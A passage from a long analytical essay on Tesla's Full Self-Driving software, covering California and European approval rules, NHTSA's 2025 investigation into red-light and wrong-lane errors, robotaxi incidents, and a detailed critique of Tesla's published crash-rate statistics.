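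Smith also noted a weakness in Widen and Koopman's legal argument. They relied on a sentence about test drivers in the SAE standard, but California's regulations referred to an older version without that sentence. He also disagreed with them about customers. The statute lets a manufacturer designate "other persons" as test drivers, and he thought the owners Tesla chose fitted that description, so Tesla could have kept its program and followed the testing rules.

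Smith's reading seems the best of the three, because it explains why the permit system exists. But it ties regulation partly to a product's name, so a company could build the same software, give it a more modest name and avoid the rules. Tesla eventually did much the same when it replaced "Beta" with "Supervised".

Tesla doesn't appear to have answered Widen and Koopman directly. Electrek made the best case for the company before their paper appeared, arguing that Level 2 differs from higher levels in who is responsible, and that the driver was responsible in everything Tesla had released. That is correct about customers' legal position, but it is also true of a test driver in any prototype. Later events support Widen and Koopman's view of Tesla's aim, since its Robotaxis now run a later version of the software without a supervisor. Tesla was also right about what it had sold, which still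 needs a supervising driver in December 2026.

A permit would mainly have changed who could drive the cars and what Tesla had to disclose. California still would not have tested each new version before release. In March 2021, when employees had most of the cars, even the strictest reading of the rules would have removed only a few dozen outside participants. By the end of 2022, it would have stopped almost the entire program.

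### What California decided

Owners' videos reopened the question in December 2021, when Lena Gonzalez, who chaired the state senate's transportation committee, wrote to the DMV that she had seen videos in which only swift action by the driver seemed to have prevented a collision. In *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Beta Testing*, Gonzalez (2021) did not claim to know whether the videos were authentic, what had happened around them or how safe the software was overall. She asked the DMV because it was in a position to find out.

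DMV director Steve Gordon replied in January 2022 that the software fell outside the rules because it needed a human operator, but that the agency would "revisit" this view, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022). At the time, over 60 companies had permits to test in the state, Hawkins reported for The Verge. That October, Tesla demonstrated FSD Beta to state officials in Sacramento. Teslarati's *Tesla gives FSD Beta demonstration to California DMV* lists a Highway Patrol representative among those present, and Smith among three outside advisers. A demonstration is useful for introducing the software, but a few drives would reveal very little about errors that occur every few hundred miles.

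The California DMV eventually took action over Tesla's advertising. On December 16, 2025, it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla dropped the term from its California marketing and kept both licenses (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

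The evidence in that case included the sentence about trips with "no action required" that Widen and Koopman had used to show a Level 4 design. They had warned that Tesla needed permits if the sentence was true, and that its advertising was misleading if it wasn't. The DMV took the second position, stating that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla ran the advertisements and "cannot now". This protects buyers from a false description but doesn't protect a cyclist next to a car running a new version, because the state still doesn't check the software before Tesla releases it.

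### Approval before release in Europe

In Europe, by contrast, a carmaker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of car or system, and that approval then allows sales in other countries. Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which covers new technology that existing rules don't allow. The manufacturer has to show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. An Article 39 approval at first applies only in the country that grants it, though other countries can choose to accept it.

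The Dutch authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 only after a long series of its own tests. This has clear advantages over the American approach, because the testers were not selling the car and could refuse approval.

But approval before release did not prevent an error similar to one in the American recall. The Belgian group Johanna.be found that the car displayed the wrong limit in most 30 km/h zones, even though Belgium had run its own road tests before Flanders accepted the system. An error that common is hard to miss, so either the officials drove in few such zones or they noticed the problem and decided the driver could deal with it. The Flemish ministry replied that the driver remains fully responsible, which makes the second explanation quite plausible. In that case, more test kilometers would not have helped, because the problem was the standard the officials applied.

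Reviewing software before release also takes time. Tesla has often sent out several versions in a single quarter, and no authority could repeat RDW's year and a half of tests for each. An update can fix a dangerous fault or introduce one, as version 10.3 did, so a long review delays both good and bad changes. A workable compromise would be a full review for major versions and a short set of repeatable tests for every update, including tests of how the car handles stop signs, speed zones and turn lanes. Those tests would probably have caught the faults in the 2023 recall, but not a rare swerve toward a post.

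## Later versions and the federal investigation opened in 2025

Version 12 replaced most of Tesla's hand-written rules for city driving, but its first public drive still included an error like those of the beta years. In August 2023, Elon Musk livestreamed 45 minutes of driving on a build not yet released to customers, and he had to brake just before the 20-minute mark.

404 Media's *Elon Musk Shows Self-Driving Tesla Accelerating Into Oncoming Traffic* describes an intersection with two signals, one for the left-turn lane and one for everyone else. Musk's car was waiting at a red light in the straight-ahead lane. When the left-turn arrow turned green, the car lurched toward the cars turning in front of it. "Oh, intervention," Musk said, and told viewers this was why Tesla had not released the version yet.

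The green arrow applied to a different lane. The older software had a similar problem with signs under the Seattle monorail. An end-to-end network has to learn from examples which signal governs which lane, and in most examples a waiting car moves off when a light ahead turns green. The network may therefore have learned to go even when the green light is for another lane, though nobody outside Tesla can check.

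One intervention in 45 minutes is too little data to estimate precisely how often drivers would have to intervene with this build. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from one intervention every 8 minutes to one every 30 hours. Musk also appears to have held the camera himself while supervising, contrary to Tesla's instructions to owners.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

Customers' cars later made similar mistakes, some of which ended in crashes. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged. It covers every Tesla that has had FSD (Supervised) or FSD Beta, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles.

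NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document, counts 58 reports. Owners' complaints account for 44 of them. Another 11 are crash reports that Tesla had to file under a federal rule called the Standing General Order, and the last three are press reports. Together they include 14 crashes and 23 injuries, with no deaths. The agency sorts them roughly as follows:

| Alleged violation | Complaints | Tesla's crash reports | Press reports |
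|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light, did not stay stopped, or misread the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered an opposing lane or tried to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports belong in more than one row. The second row includes cars that ended up in an opposing lane during or just after a turn and cars that crossed a double yellow line while going straight. The third row includes one of the four situations in the 2023 recall.

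The six red-light crash reports are the strongest evidence. In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged ran a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of the crashes caused injuries. Tesla filed these reports itself and had no reason to invent them. The owners' complaints are weaker evidence because owners can misremember a light or be wrong about whether FSD was on.

In at least some of the red-light cases, the car stopped completely and then drove into the intersection, much as Musk's did. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that intersection, but the agency does not say how. Correcting the map would help only drivers in Joppa, while retraining the network might help everywhere.

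Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese article on the investigation, says the investigators concluded from these stops that the software probably detected the light and made a bad decision. That conclusion does not appear in NHTSA's opening document. A perception error is also possible, because a car could stop correctly for its own red light and then mistake another lane's green light for its own.

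The opening document does not give a software version for each report, but the complaint numbers are a good clue to the version. The lowest number in a list that NHTSA sent Tesla that December is 11590710. The Washington State owner's complaint about version 12.3.4 hitting a curb has a lower number, 11583129. If NHTSA numbers complaints in the order it receives them, every complaint on the list arrived after version 12 had reached customers. An owner could have complained late about an older version, but most of these complaints very probably concern the end-to-end network.

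They provide much less information about version 14, which Tesla released the same month the investigation opened. One of the press reports that NHTSA cited was a critical MotorTrend review of a 2023 Model Y. Three months later the magazine named version 14 the best driver-assistance system on sale.

### Can a driver catch it in time?

The driver is central to the 2025 investigation, whereas NHTSA described the defects in the 2023 recall without mentioning the driver. The agency accepts that FSD is Level 2 and that the driver remains fully responsible, but asks whether some of its maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision" because they come unexpectedly. Supervision offers no protection if even an attentive driver could not stop the car in time.

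A rough calculation for a car that drives off from a red light is fairly encouraging. Suppose it accelerates at a, the driver takes a time T to brake, and the brakes then slow the car at b. By the time it stops, it has gone past the stop line by

D = ½aT² + (aT)²/2b

With an ordinary acceleration of 2 m/s² and hard braking at 6 m/s², that gives:

| Time before the driver brakes | Distance past the line |
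|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.3 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.0 m |
| 2 seconds | 5.3 m |
| 3 seconds | 12 m |

If the nearest crossing traffic is 5 meters past the line, the driver has almost two seconds to intervene, compared with about 0.4 seconds when the car curves toward a post.

But many people look away from the road during a long red light. When the car starts moving, the driver may also assume the light has turned green, so even someone who notices at once may need another second to look up and see that it is still red. Drivers may have less time to react when the car enters an opposing lane. NHTSA wrote that some cars appeared to do this with little notice or opportunity to intervene.

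### What NHTSA asked and what Tesla has answered

By December 3, 2025, the count had reached 80. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 press reports. The increase from 58 is 38%, not the 60% that Electrek (2026) reported. Most of the increase came from 18 new complaints in the eight weeks after NHTSA made the investigation public. Owners learn from news coverage where to complain, so the increase does not show that the cars were making more mistakes.

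The December request also added railroad crossings to the alleged defect. Sina reported that a Tesla in FSD mode had driven onto railroad tracks in Pennsylvania that June. The driver and passenger got out, and a freight train hit the empty car a few minutes later.

NHTSA's questions cover almost everything that outsiders had been unable to find out from videos:

- the miles driven each month, with FSD engaged and not engaged
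- a timeline of each crash from 30 seconds before the first violation, including any steering, braking or accelerating by the driver
- how the software classified the signals, signs and lane markings, and whether that conflicted with the map
- what path it planned, and what it showed the driver
- whether an attentive driver could have intervened

The timelines would help distinguish between perception, map and planning errors. For the drives in Oakland, San Jose and Seattle, the type of error is still a guess. NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain what "beta" had meant and how it decided that a feature was ready to be offered without that label.

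Tesla had until January 19, 2026 to respond, with fines of up to $27,874 a day if it didn't. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on ten of the eleven questions. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla said that answering two other large requests from the agency at the same time was "unduly burdensome", and that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day.

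The 8,313 records came from a keyword search. Tesla told NHTSA that such searches returned many items unrelated to traffic violations, so the figure should not be read as a count of violations.

NHTSA granted a second extension in February, and in March the agency granted a third and then a fourth:

| Granted | What Tesla still owed | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Ten of the eleven answers, including mileage | February 23 |
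| February 20 | Vehicle data and video for each incident | March 9 |
| March 4 | Its tests and software changes | April 13 |
| March 20 | Crash-by-crash accounts | In stages, to April 17 |

None of this looks like a refusal to cooperate, since converting logs and video into readable files takes time and NHTSA agreed to every request. Tesla's answers do not appear to be publicly available, and the company has tried to keep similar material private before. Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Tesla told NHTSA that all its answers about the safety of its robotaxis were confidential business information.

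Even a fatal crash can be hard to interpret without the logs. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 killed 82-year-old Stephen Field in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was engaged. But the headline uses the term "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", which doesn't specify which of the two systems was in use.

In *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, Campbell (2026) reports that federal investigators found the driver in another fatal crash had overridden FSD. A count of crashes involving FSD might include both crashes, although the software's role in them could be very different. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) had the same difficulty with partly redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

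As of September 2, 2026, the traffic-violation investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina. NHTSA seems not to have made a decision by early December. That is slow but not unusual, since the agency took 17 months to move a separate investigation, opened in October 2024 into how FSD performs in poor visibility, to the next stage, an engineering analysis. At that pace, the traffic-violation case would reach the same stage in March 2027.

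### The same errors without a driver

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). A video from that month shows one of the cars going straight from a left-turn lane into a lane for oncoming traffic. NHTSA's investigation four months later covered the same two errors in customers' cars.

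A video from a driverless car is in one way better evidence than a video from an owner's car, because nobody on board can press the accelerator, delay a correction or grab the wheel too early. Whatever the car does comes from the software or from Tesla's remote staff. Tesla is also responsible for the driving.

The drawback is that the taxis are a different product, so an error in one can't establish that owners' cars make it too.

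Not all of Tesla's Robotaxi rides are driverless. Those in the San Francisco Bay Area run on FSD (Supervised), according to a footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). In Austin, the company began using the Cybercab on September 3, 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Resume* (2026), so a passenger who sees it heading into the wrong lane can't take over as an owner would.

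Later that month NHTSA received a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that the petitioner supplied three links to video footage. The agency counts four incidents, none of them a crash. The fourth may be the petition itself, which NHTSA filed under a separate complaint number.

Three videos are enough to justify a closer look. Speeding in a school zone is one of the few errors that a short clip can prove, if it shows the car's speed and that the lower limit was in force. The allegation is plausible because Zheng's team in Queensland had similar trouble with a supervised Tesla. But three videos can't show whether the taxis speed in most school zones or only a few.

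NHTSA put the fleet at about 1,000 cars. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, doubts that so many were in service, because community trackers had counted only a few dozen active cars in June. He suspects that the agency counted every car Tesla had registered for the service in Texas. NHTSA had also given the same figure in September for Cybercabs alone, when Tesla had put only a small number of them into service, so the figure looks more like a placeholder than a count.

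The agency has 120 days from receiving the petition, or until about January 21, 2027, to decide whether to open a formal investigation.

### Familiar errors over billions of miles

Several errors from the beta years clearly outlived the beta:

| Error | During the beta | Version 12 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight from a turn-only lane | 2023 recall | 2025 investigation; Austin, 2025 |
| Driving the wrong way or in an opposing lane | Oakland, 2021; Seattle, 2022 | 2025 investigation; Austin, 2025 |
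| Driving onto railroad tracks | San Jose, 2021 and 2022 | Pennsylvania, 2025 |
| Speeding in slow zones | 2023 recall | Belgium and Queensland, 2026 |

These situations are probably hard for any software that has to work out lanes and traffic rules mainly from cameras, and training a network on human driving did not make them easy. A leftover bug is an unlikely explanation because version 12 replaced so much of the older code.

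The errors may still be less frequent per mile than they were. By March 2021, drivers in the program had covered a total of about 153,000 miles. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, the total was about 6 billion, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a record of Tesla's earnings call that month. Over that distance, roughly 39,000 times as far, software with a thousandth of the earlier error rate would still have made about 39 times as many errors. By May 2026, Tesla was reporting more than 10 billion miles.

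Dividing the reports by the miles driven does not give a useful error rate either. Fifty-eight reports in 6 billion miles is about one per 100 million miles, yet a car in AMCI's tests ran a red light within about 1,000 miles. As with owners' videos, the count depends on how many errors people report, and almost nobody files a federal complaint after braking in time. Crashes per mile are an alternative measure, but they have other problems.

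Tesla's supporters can fairly say that 58 or 80 reports from such a large fleet do not show that the software is getting worse. The testers and reviewers who tried version 14 mostly found it much better. But if mileage grows faster than the error rate falls, other people on the road will face more errors in total. An error that recurs at one intersection, like the one in Joppa, may also be extremely rare across 6 billion miles and still be a regular hazard for the people who drive through it every day.

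The monthly mileage that NHTSA requested would help show how the rate has changed, especially if the agency matched it with incidents on each version. A comparison with the beta years may still be impossible, because NHTSA agreed in March 2026 that Tesla could limit its account of tests and software changes to FSD (Supervised).

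## What crash rates can and cannot show

Tesla knows how many miles its customers drive with FSD on, so it can calculate crash rates that nobody outside the company can. It has published some of them since 2023. In April 2026 Musk called the statistics "unequivocal", according to Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans* (2026).

### What Tesla counts

Tesla's first figure for FSD Beta was one crash with an airbag deployment every 3.2 million miles, according to InsideEVs' *Check Out Tesla's FSD Beta Crash Stats*. That is 0.31 crashes per million miles. The figure covers driving off the highway, and Tesla compared it with 1.53 for the average US vehicle, according to The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023). InsideEVs' *Tesla Reports Fewer Crashes, Incidents With Full Self-Driving In 2023 Vs. 2022* gives a lower FSD rate for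 2023 of 0.21, or one crash per 4.8 million miles.

In November 2025 Tesla opened a safety page for FSD (Supervised). TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* gives these distances per major collision:

- 5.1 million miles with FSD on
- 2.3 million miles for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking
- about 699,000 miles for the US average

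Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports a February 2026 update that listed 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million. With that many crashes, chance would shift the rate by only about 7% either way, so any serious problem with it lies in what Tesla counts and what comparisons it makes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, in the Substack newsletter Motorhead (2026), reports that Tesla has since raised its claim to nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

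A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. A minor collision sets off none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 0.15 seconds. Tesla used both definitions, which come from a federal regulation, in the data it prepared for European regulators.

Most of the errors in owners' videos would not count under either definition, including many curb strikes and, almost certainly, the scuffed bumper in San Jose. More seriously, hitting a pedestrian may not count. A car of mass M that hits a person of mass m at speed v slows by roughly v × m/(M + m). For an 1,800-kilogram car traveling at 28 mph, the speed in the crosswalk clip, and a 75-kilogram person, the change is 1.8 km/h, far below the threshold. Unless a restraint deployed, the collision would be missing from both rates. Tesla acknowledges on its methodology page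 that federal records of fatal crashes include some "difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types".

### Highways and city streets

Crashes that deploy airbags are much rarer per mile on highways than in cities. A system that people use mostly on highways will therefore have a low overall rate of these crashes even if it is no safer than a human driver on either kind of road.

Tesla's European filing lets readers check how much this matters. It gives crashes and miles driven in North America from January to October 2025, both for FSD on cars with Hardware 4 and for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. "Arterials" are main through roads, "urban collectors" are busier city streets, and "local access" covers residential and service roads.

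| Road | Airbag crashes per million miles, FSD | By hand | By hand ÷ FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 1.8 |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 3.2 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 2.0 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.7 |
| All roads | 0.200 | 0.507 | 2.5 |

The overall advantage of 2.5 is larger than the advantage on three of the four types of road because 63% of the FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles driven by hand. If FSD had kept its own crash rate on each type of road but driven the same mix of roads as the other cars, its advantage would have been about 1.9.

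This is still a substantial difference, and chance doesn't explain it. But 1.9 is far below the seven or ten in Tesla's publicity, which come from comparing FSD with the average American vehicle.

A change in the mix of roads can also hide improvement in the software. Motorhead puts the share of FSD miles driven off the highway at 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. More city driving would raise the overall crash rate even if the software had not become worse on any type of road.

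News reports sometimes leave out the distinction between highway and non-highway driving. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* compares 2.9 million miles per major crash for FSD with 505,000 for the average driver. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* specifies that both are non-highway figures. Tesla estimated the 505,000 figure because the federal data don't divide roads the way it does. It took the national rate and split it in the proportions it found among its own manually driven cars.

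### Towed cars and old cars

A bigger problem with the US average is that it includes milder crashes than Tesla's count of its own. A Reuters investigation published in May 2026 and reprinted by Carrier Management (2026) found that Tesla had counted its own crashes when an airbag deployed, but had based its national figure on crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag.

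The federal data also record airbag deployments, so Tesla could have compared its crashes with others of the same kind. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, made that comparison for Reuters and found that Tesla's cars went about three times as far between crashes, not ten times as Tesla had claimed. Two other researchers checked his calculation. Tesla's claim covered Autopilot as well as FSD. If a similar correction applies to the November 2025 figures, the advantage falls from sevenfold to a little over twofold.

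Tesla says on its methodology page that it considered three federal databases and chose the one for towed vehicles because it seemed closest to Tesla's own definition of a major collision. Of the other two, one consists mostly of crashes with only property damage, and the other covers only fatal crashes. Tesla also points out that many crashes go unreported to the police, which would make the US average look better than it is. These are reasonable grounds for choosing the database, but they don't explain why Tesla used all the crashes in it instead of only those with airbag deployments.

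Vehicle age also distorts the comparison. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles, according to Reuters. Newer cars from nearly every manufacturer have automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring, which prevent crashes whether or not the car can steer itself. Benedetti warned that even the corrected figure doesn't mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver.

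Tesla's best reply is to point to the comparison within its own fleet, which it calls "the most direct and statistically valid". That comparison removes the mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by towing, and most of the difference in the cars' ages. Some age difference remains because the FSD figures in the European filing cover only cars with Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023, while the hand-driven group includes older cars.

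### Who is driving, and when

Young drivers crash far more often than middle-aged ones, and few of them own a new Tesla with an expensive software option. Koopman suggests that FSD owners may be more mature drivers who live in wealthier areas with better roads.

Comparing Teslas with Teslas doesn't necessarily solve this, because the people who turn FSD on may differ from those who don't. Suppose drivers who crash three times as often as everyone else account for a fifth of the hand-driven miles and none of the FSD miles. They alone would make the hand-driven crash rate 1.4 times as high, and adjusting for them would shrink FSD's advantage from 1.9 to about 1.4. These proportions are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones because Tesla hasn't published the drivers' ages.

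One study in Tesla's filing comes closer to comparing the same people. It covers lane changes in cars with Hardware 4 whose owners had all enabled FSD but didn't always use it. On highways, the cars had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million by hand. The rate by hand was about a hundred times higher, although FSD only about halves the rate of minor collisions on highways overall. The gap is so large that the lane changes probably differed in kind. People driving by hand may, for example, make more late, hurried lane changes.

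Drivers also choose when to use the software, and many of those in the Delft interviews switched it off in heavy traffic or on unfamiliar roads. Tesla says in its filing that its fleet data don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation is. It calls the results "observational associations", which is hard to reconcile with Musk's word "unequivocal".

### Five seconds or thirty

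Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so its count includes many crashes in which the driver grabbed the wheel too late. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, and Koopman and Reuters list the shorter window among the flaws in Tesla's method.

A car going 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so the federal 30-second window will include some crashes that had nothing to do with the software. But Tesla's five-second window can be too short. If a driver takes over, loses control and hits something a little after the five seconds are up, Tesla counts the crash as hand-driven. If 50 crashes in the table were of this kind, moving them to the FSD side would raise its total from 382 to 432, or 13%, while the hand-driven total of 12,668 would hardly change. Tesla could settle how much the choice of window matters by publishing the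 rates for both.

A very severe crash may destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it received no data. Since this can happen with FSD on or off, it may not much change the comparison between Teslas using FSD and those driven without it, but it does make Teslas look safer than they are compared with the US average.

### Revisions and raw data

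Outside researchers distrust Tesla's figures partly because the company revised several years of crash rates from its older Autopilot reports in January 2023. The revision also merged two categories, driving by hand with active safety features and driving by hand without them. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared the old and new numbers. In the last quarter of 2018, the two original rates were 63.3 and 80.0 crashes per 100 million miles. The new combined rate was 81.3, higher than either.

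Tesla's revised crash rate for driving without Autopilot combined two earlier rates, one for cars with active safety features and one for cars without them. The combined rate should fall between the two, but it was higher than both in 8 of the 11 quarters Goodall could check. Tesla said it had removed duplicated mileage and events that didn't meet its definition of a crash. Removing miles raises a crash rate, so that could account for part of the change. But the new rate stayed close to the old rate for cars without active safety features, even though automatic braking turns on at the start of every drive. Goodall thought Tesla might have left out some of the crashes and miles with those features on. The revision made manual driving look more dangerous and Autopilot better by comparison.

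Goodall didn't claim to know what had happened, and the revision concerned Autopilot rather than FSD, but he still has it in mind. In The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*, he says that FSD seems on the surface to perform fairly well in the November 2025 report, but that he puts "very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions".

The European filing improves on a headline rate by giving the number of crashes and miles for each type of road. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch authority. RDW told Reuters that it had verified and audited the data Tesla collected during testing, but did not say whether it had checked the US statistics, according to Sina Tech's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a watchdog group, wants Tesla to give its raw data to a university. EVWire reports that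 a newer set of European data covers about 70,000 customers from April to August 2026, but this data also comes from Tesla.

Two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA in June 2026 whether it had ever tested Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. In the letter, published by Markey's office (2026), they also urged the agency to require companies to disclose the data and methods behind any safety claim they make publicly. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that NHTSA was reviewing the letter and that Tesla did not respond to requests for comment. Tesla had not answered detailed questions for the original investigation either.

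### Errors times misses

Even perfect data would leave a more basic difficulty. Suppose an "error" is something the software does that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. Then, leaving aside crashes that other people cause,

crashes per mile = errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses

Very different cars can have the same crash rate:

| Software | Errors per million miles | Driver misses | Crashes per million miles | Crashes with no driver |
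|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error per 100 miles | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| One error per 1,000 miles | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Suppose one driver-assistance system is ten times better than another, but its driver is ten times less attentive, so the two cars crash at the same rate. The crash rate alone can't distinguish these two cases. It also can't show how either car would do without a driver, and both would do terribly.

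For some purposes, the combined crash rate for the software and driver is the right one. It makes no difference to a cyclist beside the car whether the software or the driver prevented a collision. Someone deciding whether to use FSD on the way to work can also reasonably ask how often people crash with it on. Tesla argues similarly in its European filing, where it credits the low collision rates to the software, driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over. That is a fair defense of a supervised product, but it also means the rates can't show that the car is ready to drive itself. Waymo's figures avoid this problem because its taxis have no driver to catch mistakes.

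Tesla's own numbers for driving off the highway suggest that drivers matter a great deal:

| Period | Miles per airbag crash off the highway |
|---|---|
| First FSD Beta figure, for 2022 | 3.2 million |
| January to October 2024, Hardware 4 | 1.7 million |
| January to October 2025, Hardware 4 | 2.9 million |

The 2024 and 2025 figures are calculated from the crashes and miles in the European filing. The crash rate was much higher with version 12 than with version 10, and no lower with version 13. A change in drivers is a likelier explanation than worse software, since hardly anyone who drove all three versions would rank their quality that way. For most of 2022, drivers had to earn a good Safety Score to get the beta, and many were enthusiasts. In spring 2024, Tesla gave a free month of the software to owners who had never used it.

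Differences in method may also contribute, and the 2022 figure must be based on far fewer miles. In the 2024 data, cars with FSD on had 1.04 airbag crashes per million miles on local access roads, compared with 1.02 for Teslas driven by hand. The first figure is based on only 14 crashes, so the true rate could have been much lower or higher. Still, a clear advantage for FSD on those roads appears only in the 2025 data.

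The improvement from 2024 to 2025 is more convincing. The FSD crash rate on urban collector roads fell by 43% (95% interval: 22% to 58%). Tesla points out that drivers also disengaged the software less often. If they had merely stopped correcting its mistakes, crashes should have gone up, so the drop in both suggests that the software itself was making fewer dangerous errors.

### How closely drivers watch

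Nobody has measured the share of errors that drivers miss, and it would be very hard to do. By the rule of three, a researcher trying to show that drivers miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 errors would have to watch them catch about 30,000 in a row.

The share of errors that drivers fail to catch will probably rise as the software improves. If the software makes a dangerous error every 100 miles, someone who drives 30 miles a day will face one about twice a week. If it makes one every 10,000 miles, the same driver will wait about 11 months, and few people stay ready for that long.

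In its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA found that in 82% of the incidents it analyzed, drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. In one, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y hit a turning tractor-trailer that an attentive driver would have seen in time. These figures show that inattention plays a large part in crashes, but not how often drivers are inattentive overall, because an error that the driver catches doesn't become a crash.

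Tesla offers more reassuring evidence in its European filing. Over two months in late 2025, its cars made 513 million lane changes on FSD in North America, and only 2.5% came within seven seconds after a warning to the driver. On highways, the monitoring system detected a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD on as when drivers steered by hand.

But 2.5% of 513 million is about 13 million lane changes made just after the car warned its driver. The percentage also depends on how strict the warnings are, since a more lenient system would give fewer of them and make its drivers look more attentive. Some owners switch the software off when they are tired, which could also explain the fatigue figure.

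Older Teslas monitored drivers with a sensor that registers the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. Tesla began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021 and made it the main monitor in 2024, so drivers who kept their eyes on the road no longer had to keep tugging at the wheel. The camera is probably a better measure of attention on a highway, where the main danger is that people stop looking, because a hand on the wheel shows very little about where someone is looking.

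In a city the trade-off is less clear. When a car curves toward a post one meter away, the driver may have about 0.4 seconds to notice and react. A driver with their hands in their lap could be watching the road perfectly and still react too late. The camera also can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 driver-assistance systems. It looked at how well each system monitored the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalated, and what it did if the driver ignored them. IIHS rated Autopilot, FSD Beta and nine other systems "poor", and only one system, from Lexus, "acceptable".

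So Tesla was not unusually bad by industry standards. The institute tested software from before the December 2023 recall, which was supposed to improve driver monitoring, and from before the camera became the main monitor. Its rating is therefore good evidence about the late beta but weak evidence about the current product. The institute also rated safeguards, not crashes, so the rating doesn't show that Tesla drivers missed more errors than drivers of other cars.

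In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while the car drove, and might allow it within a month or two, after looking closely at the safety statistics. Six months later Tesla had not approved texting, according to Reuters. The safety statistics describe drivers who were supposed to be watching the road. If Tesla let them text, they would almost certainly miss a larger share of the software's errors, and the old crash rate would no longer apply.

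### What "engaged" means in a federal crash report

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers to report severe crashes they know of in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, and it works reasonably well for that. The agency learned of the red-light crashes in the 2025 investigation partly from these reports.

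The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles people drove or how many cars have the system, so, as Goodall points out, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. It also doesn't cover near misses, traffic violations or passing a stopped school bus unless a crash results. Even comparing the number of reports from different companies is unfair, because a company whose cars send back data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to call.

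Tesla reported a record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Total FSD mileage had grown from 8.2 billion miles in February to more than 10 billion by May, so one would expect a record number of crashes even if the software were improving. The count also combines FSD and Autopilot crashes.

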